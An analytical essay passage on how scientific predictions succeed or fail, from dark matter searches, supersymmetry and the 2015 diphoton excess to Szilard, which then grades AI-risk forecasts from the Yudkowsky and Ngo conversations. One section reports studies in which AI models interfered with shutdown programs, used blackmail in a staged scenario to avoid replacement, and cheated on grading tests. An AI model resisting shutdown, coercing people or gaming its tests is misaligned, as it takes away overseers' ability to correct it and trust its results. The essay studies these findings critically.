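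The XENONnT detector in Italy found no excess of such events in 3.1 tonne-years of data (the mass of xenon multiplied by the observation time). *WIMP Dark Matter Search using a 3.1 Tonne-Year Exposure* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) ruled out cross-sections above 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ square centimetres for a 30 GeV particle hitting a proton or neutron. The team fixed their method before looking at the new data in the region where a signal would appear, a precaution that nobody took with the eclipse plates of 1919. The LUX-ZEPLIN detector (LZ) in South Dakota has the strongest limit, 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres at 40 GeV (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026, *Hunting dark matter*).

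One early candidate, a heavy neutrino that would scatter from nuclei by exchanging Z bosons, should have a cross-section of around 10⁻³⁹ cm². Experimenters ruled it out in the 1980s. Some WIMPs, including certain superpartners, could still lie below LZ's limit, which is several hundred million times lower than that cross-section. Experiments can't keep lowering the limit this way indefinitely, however, because the detectors have begun to register neutrinos from the sun, which also strike nuclei and are very hard to tell from dark matter.

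There have been claims of detection. For more than two decades, the DAMA/LIBRA experiment in Italy has reported a yearly rise and fall in its signal that dark matter could cause, but Kahlhoefer and colleagues note that this result conflicts with many other experiments under the usual assumptions. On 1 September 2026, LZ announced one unexplained event. *Inelastic Self-interacting Dark Matter and LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV Event* (2026) gives its energy as 248 keV, far higher than ordinary WIMP collisions usually produce. The significance is 2.6 standard deviations after allowing for the number of places where a signal might have appeared. *UK-led analysis behind intriguing dark matter results* (2026), from STFC, expresses this as a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds would produce such a result. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter," LZ's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said in SLAC's *LZ sees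 surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026).

### The diphoton excess

Historians will never recover every idea that nineteenth-century astronomers had about Mercury's orbit. But particle physicists now post almost all their papers on a public server within days of writing them, so researchers can count nearly every explanation of a new result, including the wrong ones.

On 15 December 2015 the two largest experiments at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons with a combined energy of about 750 GeV than expected. A new particle of that mass decaying into two photons would produce such an excess, and the Standard Model has no such particle. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) puts the probability of a chance excess this large anywhere in the range searched at 1.8% for one experiment and 5.5% for the other.

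Theorists responded within days. About three weeks later, *The 750GeV diphoton excess* (2016) listed well over 140 references, most of them apparently papers on the excess. Physicists call such a rush "ambulance chasing", and Backović (2016) modelled it in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*. He assumed that interest fades and ideas run out, so that the average number of new papers on day t is proportional to 1/t, and the total rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Using the first 50 days of data, he forecast 271 papers by 1 June 2016, give or take 33, and about 304 by 1 September.

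The forecast was too low. Theorists had written roughly 500 papers by August, though Backović had assumed no important news in the meantime, but both experiments had presented updated analyses in March. In August, with much more data, ATLAS and CMS reported that the bump had disappeared. It had been a statistical fluctuation, so none of the theorists' explanations was correct.

The 500 papers were not independent failures, because they shared one false premise, as Mendeleev's predictions among the rare earths did. They also began with an observation, so the 750 GeV particle was not a theory-driven prediction, though many of the papers went on to predict further particles or decays that nobody had seen. The episode mainly shows how easily theory can accommodate a result. If hundreds of different theories can explain a bump that isn't real, explaining a real one is weak evidence for a theory.

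Backović fitted the same model to eight earlier episodes:

| Announced | Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Unparticles, a proposed kind of matter without a definite mass | No evidence; interest faded |
| October 2008 | Too many positrons in cosmic rays | Excess confirmed; source disputed |
| December 2010 | Top quarks fly forward too often | Better calculations and more data removed most of it |
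| April 2011 | Extra particle jets alongside W bosons | Refuted |
| September 2011 | Neutrinos faster than light | Experimental error |
| April 2012 | Gamma rays at 130 GeV from the galaxy | Faded with more data |
| March 2014 | Traces of gravitational waves from the early universe | Mostly dust in our galaxy |
| June 2015 | Too many pairs of W or Z bosons | Faded with more data |

None of the eight episodes has led to the discovery of a new particle, but Backović chose them himself and left out at least one that did. In December 2011 the LHC experiments reported hints of a Higgs boson near 125 GeV, which also prompted many papers and turned out to be real.

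LZ's event has started another rush of papers. *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (2026), which considers an ordinary explanation, and *A Narrow Neutrino Window for the LZ Event* (2026) together cite at least 16 papers on how to interpret it. Several propose the higgsino, the superpartner of the Higgs boson. One physicist has put a map of this literature online. LZ will run until about 2028, according to *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026), so it should collect more data to test these explanations.

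### Refuted, deferred or dropped

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| Proton decay in the simplest SU(5) theory | Refuted in 1983 |
| Proton decay in other unified theories | Deferred to longer lifetimes |
| Superpartners light enough for LEP | Refuted in the simplest versions |
| Superpartners in general | Deferred to higher energies |
| Heavy neutrinos as dark matter | Refuted in the 1980s |
| WIMPs in general | Pending, with weaker interactions than first expected |
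| A new particle at 750 GeV | Refuted in 2016 |
| Unparticles | Largely dropped |

Theorists sometimes revise a refuted prediction, as they did with the axion. In 1978 Steven Weinberg and Wilczek independently predicted this light particle, and experiments ruled out their version within a few years. Other theorists then changed the theory so that axions would interact far more weakly, and physicists are still looking for them. Revising the theory may turn out to have been the right decision. Dirac's prediction of the anti-electron was also a revision, since he had first identified the holes in his theory with protons.

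Moving supersymmetry's predictions to higher masses is harder to defend, because it weakens the reason for believing in superpartners. Naturalness implied that they should be light. If their mass doubles, the cancellation has to be four times as precise, and at 10,000 GeV the theory requires the kind of coincidence it was meant to remove. The National reported that some of the losers in Copenhagen insisted a more powerful accelerator would find the particles. They may be right, but the argument that led people to expect superpartners at the LHC gives much less support to this prediction. The case for WIMPs has weakened less, because the calculation of their abundance doesn't determine how strongly they should scatter from xenon.

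Predictions that theorists stop working on are the easiest to lose from the record. In Backović's data, the number of papers on unparticles fell in a smooth exponential decline, without an experiment that ruled them out. Georgi proposed unparticles 33 years after SU(5). Few people outside the field will have heard of them, whereas SU(5) still appears in textbooks, partly because physicists built large detectors to test it.

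### Forecasts or explorations?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that her colleagues had chosen theories for their beauty when they had no data to guide them. Naturalness was one of the main criteria she criticized. Calling a cancellation of one part in 10³³ improbable requires knowing how likely the different possible values were, and nobody knows that because we can observe only one universe. The Standard Model's equations still work with the cancellation.

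Defenders of naturalness can cite three earlier successes, but only one was a prediction. In 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark by arguing that the difference between the masses of two kaons would be too large unless a new quark appeared at a few GeV. Physicists applied the argument to the positron and the rho meson after experimenters had found them. Corrections to the electron's energy would be implausibly large without the positron, and those to the masses of pions would be too large without the rho meson. The list also leaves out dark energy, whose density is smaller than naturalness suggests by dozens of powers of ten.

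Another common reply to Hossenfelder is that theorists were exploring possibilities rather than forecasting. A paper on superpartners describes what would follow if they existed, and it can be good work even if they don't. This seems right for the diphoton excess. *What Makes A Discovery* recalls that even the most enthusiastic theorists put the odds of new physics at about even. That recollection comes from years later, but papers on the excess did generally treat the particle as a hypothesis.

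For supersymmetry, the reply fits the papers better than it fits what many leading theorists believed. Wilczek's bet specified a machine, a sum of money and a date, so it was a forecast. Peskin would probably not have been shocked if he had regarded light superpartners as only one possibility among many. The Copenhagen signatures are weaker evidence, because a bottle of cognac is a small stake. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who signed "Yes", explained in Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet*, "It was just such a jovial atmosphere, I figured, why not?" He took the wider failure more seriously, and told an interviewer that in 30 years theorists had not made one correct prediction that experimenters had seen.

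The amount of work also suggests more than casual exploration. *Reflections and Impressionistic Portrait* (2012), written after a conference in Minnesota, estimated that there were 2,500 to 3,000 active theorists in high-energy physics, and that many of the younger ones had never worked on anything beyond supersymmetry or string theory. People sometimes spend careers on ideas they consider unlikely, so this doesn't show how probable the theorists thought superpartners were. In Copenhagen, David Gross, who lost a separate bet, advised young physicists, "Don't follow your elders," but said he would go on believing in supersymmetry himself.

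But theorists had never all agreed. Arkani-Hamed recalled that many people had loudly criticised the basic picture of supersymmetry well before the LHC started. Of the 44 physicists who signed in 2011, 20 expected a superpartner within five years and 24 did not. They were a self-selected group, and the LHC had already been running for more than a year, but the split suggests that about half of the experts seriously expected light superpartners, while the rest thought that forecast was mistaken.

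## How writing on AI risk uses past predictions

Writers on AI risk argue about machines that nobody has built, and some support their case with stories of people who foresaw something unfamiliar in physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky does this often. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warned about AI smarter than any human before today's AI companies existed. He expects such an AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. He and the people he debates have also made predictions about AI itself, and some are now old enough to check.

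### Einstein's confidence

In a well-known anecdote, a journalist asks Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse measurements contradicted general relativity. Einstein replies that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory is correct. Yudkowsky defends this answer in his essay "Einstein's Arrogance" (2007).

He measures evidence in bits. One bit is enough evidence to halve the number of possible hypotheses, so 27 bits can single out one hypothesis among:

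2²⁷ ≈ 134 million

To pick the right theory out of 100 million candidates, a scientist needs about 27 bits of evidence. With only 20 bits, about 100 candidates would remain. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein could not have thought of his equations unless he already had enough evidence to rule out nearly all the alternatives. If this took 29.3 bits, it would be a strange coincidence if he had collected 29.5, which is enough to notice the theory but leaves the odds close to even. He had probably collected many more, so he could be almost certain before anyone photographed the eclipse.

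This argument's weakness is that it starts from a theory we know to be right. The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been lucky. A theorist can also single out one idea from millions because it is beautiful, without much evidence for it. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices in the ether. Physicists worked on the idea for about two decades and then lost confidence in it, although no experiment had clearly refuted it. As late as 1903, Michelson wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not".

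Einstein's own work also fits the argument badly. He spent more than a year on a wrong version of general relativity, and its failure to account for Mercury's orbit helped persuade him to abandon it. In 1911 he had published a figure for the bending of starlight that was half the correct value. If Einstein's attention to a theory were strong evidence that it was true, he should have been almost certain of these mistaken ideas as well. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because he could use physical principles to discard most of the possible theories before comparing any of them with data.

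MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance*, reopened the discussion, and a commenter called JoshuaZ tested the argument on other episodes. Two fit. Johannes Kepler's observations were so accurate that an ellipse matched the planets' orbits as soon as he tried it, and Newton's law of gravity immediately yielded Kepler's laws. But chemists long had two theories of burning with about equal support, one that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston and the other that they take something from the air. Both explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. For dark matter, physicists have many candidates and eliminate them slowly. JoshuaZ concluded that Yudkowsky's account suits much of the history of physics and astronomy, but not every field.

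Even the Kepler example is selective, because it leaves out an earlier theory that delighted him but was wrong. Before finding that the planets move in ellipses, Kepler explained their spacing by fitting regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits.

Another commenter pointed out that the eclipse tested general relativity under conditions where almost any theory built on Einstein's starting principles would give the same answer. Einstein was much less sure about gravitational waves. In 1936 he wrote a paper arguing that they don't exist, but physicists detected them in 2015.

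### Deep theories and advance predictions

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed a similar question with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic. Yudkowsky bases much of his argument on expected utility, a rule for choosing between actions:

expected utility = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability × value

He expects any AI that can solve many new problems to end up choosing roughly in this way, whether or not its designers intended it. Such an AI would steer towards the outcomes it values most, which may not be the ones people want. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had already made, arguing that a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can check ought to shed light on something people can check.

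Yudkowsky answered that a deep theory's predictions often look obvious because people have already made them for shallower reasons. Evolutionary psychology, for example, implies that people will enjoy sex. A critic can dismiss this as common sense, although few other theories of the mind imply it. He also said there are only two known examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, so everyone has to reason from evidence they already have. He would have liked a theory with a string of detailed successes, but thought people without one should still reason as best they can, but with less confidence.

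Ngo thought this overlooked how easily people overestimate an elegant theory's fit with facts they already know. He considered new predictions almost the only reliable protection against that mistake. He later said he wanted predictions mainly to distinguish a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor. Without them, he couldn't tell Yudkowsky's theory from grand theories of markets or complex systems that seem to explain everything after the fact.

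Yudkowsky replied by suggesting that Ngo had learned to expect bold predictions from any powerful theory because Newtonian gravity had predicted Neptune. He thought Ngo was now demanding the same of an idea more like probability or arithmetic, which nobody expects to make such predictions. In his view, the right question is whether a future AI will resemble the abstract agent in the theory.

That is a fair distinction, but it means the success with Neptune doesn't support his forecast. It also moves the uncertainty to the step of applying the theory. Lowell used a law of gravity that was accurate enough for his calculation and still predicted a planet that doesn't exist.

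Another AI safety researcher, John Wentworth, offered a new prediction. Some bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back again, but the round trip wastes energy, so bacteria that use resources efficiently should shut down one of the two pathways at any given time. Wentworth added that if a bacterium ran both, he would expect biologists to find that the cycle did something useful, and that finding nothing would count heavily against the theory. Astronomers had defended Newton's law in the same way for both Uranus and Mercury, and were right only about Uranus, but Wentworth at least said in advance what would count as failure.

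### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin by separating "easy calls" from "hard calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Similarly, a person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls the passage one of the book's best.

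*Book Review*, a sympathetic review that quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length, gives their other examples. They consider it fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually do anything the laws of physics allow, but much harder to predict when. They do not claim to know when superhuman AI will arrive or what the headlines will be in two years. But their one easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build such an AI will by default lose control of it.

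Someone can be sure that an ice cube in water will melt without knowing any of the details, but that doesn't show that AI is a similar case. People have watched many ice cubes melt, and physicists can explain why they do. There are vastly more ways to arrange the molecules with the heat spread evenly than with it concentrated in the water. Anyone can calculate the odds of a lottery from its rules. Predictions about ice cubes and lotteries aren't theory-driven, because both concern events that have happened many times before.

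For AI to be an easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that nearly all ways of building it lead to the same outcome. They argue that training gives an AI preferences nobody can predict, and that hardly any of these would be best served by keeping people alive. The dispute is about this argument, which the ice cube only illustrates. *Book Review* accepts the argument but adds "probably", because its author is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die.

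The rule that people eventually do whatever physics allows can't be refuted, because it sets no date. If a critic points out that sending people to Mars is possible but nobody has done it, a defender can reply that it hasn't happened yet. The prediction that protons decay survived in the same way each time an experiment raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime.

### Szilard, Fermi and the chain reaction

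*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the book's website, describes how the physicist thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the idea behind the atomic bomb, while crossing a London street in September 1933. He later took his concerns to Isidor Rabi, who asked for Enrico Fermi's opinion. Fermi replied "Nuts!", and explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi reconsidered and eventually joined Szilard in keeping the work secret, although he remained a sceptic almost until he built the first reactor.

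Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a person can sometimes recognise before everyone else that a technology is possible, and that even a great expert's first reaction to a drastic change may be a poor guide. They ask what physical argument Fermi had for saying "Nuts!", and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him. They do not conclude that every remote danger deserves attention, since some are too unlikely.

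The story skips the years between Szilard's idea and his 1939 conversation with Fermi. During those years Szilard looked for a chain reaction in several elements, including beryllium and indium, without success. By December 1938 he was ready to give up his secret patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin obtained the first evidence that uranium atoms split, which neither Szilard nor Fermi had predicted. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he had been testing the wrong elements and needed someone else's discovery to find the right one.

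Fermi also had reason for his doubts. A chain reaction needs each splitting atom to release neutrons that split others, and when he and Szilard first argued about it, nobody had shown that splitting uranium released any. Fermi had already proposed an experiment to find out. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

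One defence of Fermi is that the earth had never exploded in a chain reaction, which might have suggested that such reactions were impossible. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fermi was wrong, so the real lesson is that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. This is close to hindsight bias, because they judge the reasoning by the outcome. A single case can't show that Fermi's 10% estimate was bad, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But Rabi's point holds whether or not Szilard turned out to be right. Even at 10%, it made sense to keep the research from Nazi Germany, and Fermi deserves the credit Yudkowsky and Soares give him for changing his behaviour before he was convinced.

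In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the first reactor to show how small a margin of safety can be. The number of neutrons grows or shrinks from one generation to the next:

neutrons in the next generation = k × neutrons in this one

The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. About 0.65% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. While the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons to grow, it grows slowly enough for people to control. If k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, the reaction no longer depends on them and runs away. Fermi, Szilard and their team knew all this before they built the reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies, by contrast, grow their systems by training and don't understand what goes on inside them.

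This comparison is stronger than the story about Szilard's idea because it doesn't depend on anyone's sudden foresight. But the team's knowledge came largely from measurements on small samples of uranium, so the comparison supports small-scale testing of a technology at least as much as it supports trust in theory.

Yudkowsky has used other history less accurately. Ngo was right when he said in 2021 that nobody needed deep principles to build the first engines, but he accepted Yudkowsky's claim that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines. Measurements of heat did help James Watt improve them. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier complains more generally that it is full of examples that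 don't quite make sense.

### Lists of warnings

Another complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares choose examples to suit their case. In a Guardian review, David Shariatmadari countered the book's examples of ignored warnings with warnings that did not come true. The complaint is fair to the extent that the examples are meant to show how often people who warn of disaster are right.

Sceptics make the same mistake when they collect failed prophecies of doom. They often cite Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Others cite rulers who feared coffee. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised such arguments in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He objects that a fear that proved groundless shows only that people sometimes worry about the wrong thing, which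 nobody denies. To show that a new fear is probably groundless too, a sceptic needs some idea of how often fears come true, which one or a few chosen examples can't provide. Two writers could give readers opposite impressions of the same record if one listed only the warnings that came true and the other only those that didn't.

Warnings are also harder to score than predictions of new planets, because people can act on them. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase out the gases. If the worst damage never happens, a careless critic may count the warning as a false alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that people avoided some disasters because somebody insisted on talking about them.

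Anyone alive to count past warnings of human extinction will find that none has come true so far, and this would be the case whether the danger had been tiny or large. In another of the 2021 conversations, Ngo raised a similar argument about nuclear war, that survivors may underestimate how close they came to disaster because the people who died can't report it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman both declined to rely on it. Most warnings concern smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them, so counting those warnings would avoid the problem.

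People can also use the same history to support opposite conclusions. Ngo suggested that if someone had told Yudkowsky in the 1930s what would happen with nuclear weapons over the next 80 years, he would have called it "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said that things had gone surprisingly well by the standards of earlier wars. The physicists who foresaw the bomb were right about the technology, but anyone who concluded that countries would soon destroy each other with it would have been wrong. Ngo and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from Covid-19. Yudkowsky cited the American officials who stopped hospitals from using their own tests as a sign that governments would handle AI incompetently. Ngo replied that governments had shown they would restrict a new technology to avoid even a small risk, despite enormous losses. He offered this to show that Yudkowsky was picking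 the pessimistic interpretation, not as his main forecast.

Yudkowsky complained in turn that people applied strict standards selectively. Ngo had asked him to respond to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which argues that AI will transform the economy gradually. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Ngo had asked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. His question was reasonable, and it applies to nearly everyone who writes about advanced AI.

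### A conversation from 2021, graded

The conversations between Yudkowsky and Ngo are useful as evidence because they took place in writing, on known dates, and MIRI published them, so neither man could easily leave out what he had said when recounting them later. In a conversation from late 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any predictions of what AI would be able to do before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's broad abilities. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind". He added that, on his view of the future, he shouldn't expect to know this except in rare flashes.

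Yudkowsky had consistently said that the path to AGI was hard to predict and the destination easy. Because he made no predictions about the path, his theory had no record of either failure or success on the part of the question that anyone could check. He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, with "something like an advance prediction" of what a language model such as GPT-3 could do. Yudkowsky took this as some evidence for Amodei's view of AI, though not enough to convince him that much larger versions of GPT-3 would match humans.

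The two then discussed how far AI could get with what Yudkowsky called shallow thinking, such as recognising and recombining patterns. He was "pretty sure" he would not wake up to a headline that GPT-4 was writing reasonable and correct science papers. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for a GPT-5 with the same design as GPT-3 but more layers and training. He would be surprised if people found a way to produce science from shallow thinking within five years, but he could not rule it out. His example was a machine that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

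Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", referring to the board game Go, which computers had mastered in 2016. He expected mathematics to need new techniques, but a smaller change than Go had needed after chess. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go.

AI has since become much better at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on it was about 5% in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) describes a collection that appeared on 6 October. Many of the papers include proofs that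 a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, and mathematicians have had hardly any time to read them.

Progress in the rest of science is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

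The table grades the clearest claims from the two conversations:

| Claim in 2021 | Made by | Position in October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics will yield to shallow methods, with some new techniques | Ngo | AI solves research-level problems, but "shallow" is disputed | Largely right |
| GPT-4 may discuss advanced science better than a person of low intelligence | Ngo | It could | Right |
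| A GPT-5 that is only a larger GPT-3 won't write correct science papers | Yudkowsky | The real GPT-5 differed in more than size | Not tested as worded |
| AI will master mathematics before it designs advanced nanotechnology | Yudkowsky | No such nanotechnology exists | Right so far |
| AI without much general intelligence will stay below most people at science | Yudkowsky | Depends on whether current AI has general intelligence | Disputed |
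| Chatbots will act as humanlike anime companions | Yudkowsky | Several companies sell them | Right, but tentative |
| AGI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are on the market | Yudkowsky | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers | Wrong |
| Economic growth will stay on trend until AGI arrives | Yudkowsky | AGI has not clearly arrived | Pending |

Several of these grades depend on wording. Yudkowsky specified a GPT-5 that was GPT-3 with more layers and more training. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 had also learned, by trial and error, to work through problems in many steps before answering. It helped researchers with parts of their work but didn't routinely write sound papers on its own. A strict grader could give Yudkowsky credit because the event he doubted didn't happen, though a stricter one would withhold it because nobody built the system he described.

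His five-year period ends in late 2026. The surprise he could imagine may have happened just before then, if a mathematics paper counts as a science paper. But he had set mathematics apart as the easier subject, and if the paper doesn't count for that reason, the evidence is much weaker.

The word "shallow" makes Ngo's prediction harder to assess. The prediction looks impressive if today's systems, which combine pattern recognition with long chains of small steps, count as shallow. But Yudkowsky had said that if an AI trained on scientific papers began producing good science, it had probably learned something deep. On that reading, no achievement could show that shallow thinking was enough. The claim about AI "without much general intelligence" is hard to test for the same reason, since an AI that beats most people at science might have acquired some general intelligence.

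Yudkowsky thought many published papers contribute nothing to science, so he wouldn't have been impressed if an AI had got its papers through peer review. Ngo said at the time that this view was not unreasonable but made it harder to find a test on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky then found that three MIT students had already fooled journals with papers written by a program.

The grade for the prediction about self-driving cars depends heavily on which version the grader uses. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Two months later, before publication, he added that he had put this incautiously and should have called it a very tentative guess. The correction was honest and appeared next to the original. A grader who used only the corrected version would be more lenient, because the failure of a tentative guess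 is weak evidence against the theory behind it.

The table is a small sample from two people, and many of its entries were answers to questions they hadn't prepared for. Ngo's record is somewhat better, but he made fewer and safer claims. Yudkowsky also suggested the useful rule that a graph drawn now on which AI progress looks smooth shouldn't impress anyone unless someone at the time used that graph to predict the right abilities. For the history of AI, he recommended asking two people who had been there, separately, instead of someone who had learned only the parts that explain the present, which is the kind of history Butterfield criticized.

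### A retold success and a dropped date

AI safety writers now probably retell Steve Omohundro's prediction more often than any other. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal. An AI can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

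In 2025 researchers reported behaviour of this kind. Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a program that was supposed to shut them down, and Anthropic found that models from several companies used blackmail in a staged scenario to avoid being replaced. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a different test, in which models made positive judgments about 74% of the time. When the experimenters told them that positive judgments would bring "punishment", the figure dropped to 3% for the same material. The reviewer, who had been sceptical of Yudkowsky and Soares, took this as a sign that the models were acting on expected consequences, which he called a gesture towards having goals.

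This is a success for Omohundro, who published the argument long before anyone could run such tests. But experimenters often designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour, and the models had been trained on internet text that includes many stories about AI resisting shutdown. They may be imitating those stories, in which case the prediction came true for a reason Omohundro didn't give. Retellings also leave out some of the other drives he predicted. He expected advanced AI to guard against counterfeit success, meaning a high score without the real achievement. Researchers have often caught current models cheating on the tests used to train or grade them, which doesn't fit this drive well. Defenders can reply that he was describing more capable systems.

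In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson writes that since he failed to see as far ahead as they did, the least he can do is update his views.

Yudkowsky's older predictions make his record look worse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws on his early papers, blog posts and mailing-list messages, and concludes that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided his work at each stage of his career. The older beliefs turned out to be wrong, and those still unresolved look overconfident. In 1999, for example, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to wipe out humanity by default.

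A list of his views should also include the ones he has given up, or it will contain only those not yet tested. It would be unfair, though, to give a young man's forecast the same weight as his mature work. In 2021 he still expected something like the nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems* (1992), with allowance for Drexler's mistakes, but by then he thought that inventing it would take an AI capable of deep thought. He had dropped the date but not the prediction itself, much as supporters of supersymmetry continued to predict superpartners but at higher masses.

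Yudkowsky has been more open about another error. In 2008 he argued with Hanson about whether AI would advance suddenly, focusing on the possibility that an AI would improve its own design. Before that could happen, companies made rapid progress by training larger systems with far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had been mistaken, but that this didn't refute his argument about self-improvement, which had been about a later stage. Ngo thought the mistake should still have lowered his confidence. He said that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less sure that self-improvement mattered most.

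## Could contemporaries have told the difference?

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between easy and hard calls assumes that people can pick out the reliable predictions before anyone tests them. If they can, a long list of failures matters much less, because nobody needs to rely on the weak predictions. Checking this assumption means judging past predictions only by what people knew before the outcome.

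### Three pairs

Each pair in the table contains a successful prediction and a similar one that failed or is still pending. Le Verrier predicted both Neptune and Vulcan, Dirac proposed the anti-electron and the monopole in the same paper, and many physicists expected the LHC to find both the Higgs boson and superpartners. The scores run from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong) and reflect what was known at the date shown. For known alternatives, 2 means experts knew of no serious rival, 1 means they knew of rivals but something had to fill the gap, and 0 means the gap may not have needed filling.

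| Prediction | Precision | Expert agreement | Earlier success of the method | Known alternatives | Deadline for refutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune, 1846 | 2 (position, mass and orbit) | 1 (approval, but little searching) | 1 (excellent for Newton's law, unproven for unseen planets) | 1 (weaker gravity far from the sun, for example) | 2 (a search of one small area) | 7 |
| Vulcan, 1860 | 1 (an orbit based on one reported sighting) | 1 (honours for the observer, but some doubters) | 2 (Neptune) | 1 (a belt of small bodies, for example) | 1 (eclipses, though small bodies could escape notice) | 6 |
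| Anti-electron, 1931 | 2 (mass and charge) | 0 (hardly anyone took it seriously) | 1 (an accurate equation, but a false start with protons) | 1 (a fault in the theory) | 0 (none) | 4 |
| Monopole, 1931 | 1 (strength, but no mass) | 0 (a doubtful referee) | 1 (the same method) | 0 (quantum mechanics works without monopoles) | 0 (none) | 2 |
| Higgs boson, 2007 | 1 (decays, but no exact mass) | 2 (nearly unanimous) | 2 (the W, the Z and the top quark) | 1 (other mechanisms) | 2 (the LHC) | 8 |
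| Superpartners, 2007 | 0 (dozens of unknown masses) | 1 (divided) | 1 (symmetries had worked before, but LEP had found nothing) | 0 (an unexplained coincidence) | 1 (the LHC, but the masses could be higher) | 3 |

Only precision favours the successful prediction in all three pairs. Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point his telescope, and Dirac could give the anti-electron's mass but not the monopole's. Nobody knew the Higgs boson's mass, but Quigg (2007) notes in *Higgs Bosons, Electroweak Symmetry Breaking* that physicists could easily calculate how it would decay once they assumed a value.

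A deadline favours the successful prediction in two pairs, and so do the known alternatives. Expert agreement favours the success only for the Higgs boson. Earlier success favours the failure in Le Verrier's case, because his method had already found a planet when he announced Vulcan but not when he predicted Neptune. The totals rank the success above the failure in every pair, but they also rank the failed Vulcan prediction above the successful prediction of the anti-electron.

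Contemporaries did have more specific reasons to doubt Vulcan. The object Lescarbault described was much too small to cause Mercury's drift, and Emmanuel Liais, who was watching the sun from Brazil at the time, reported that nothing had crossed it.

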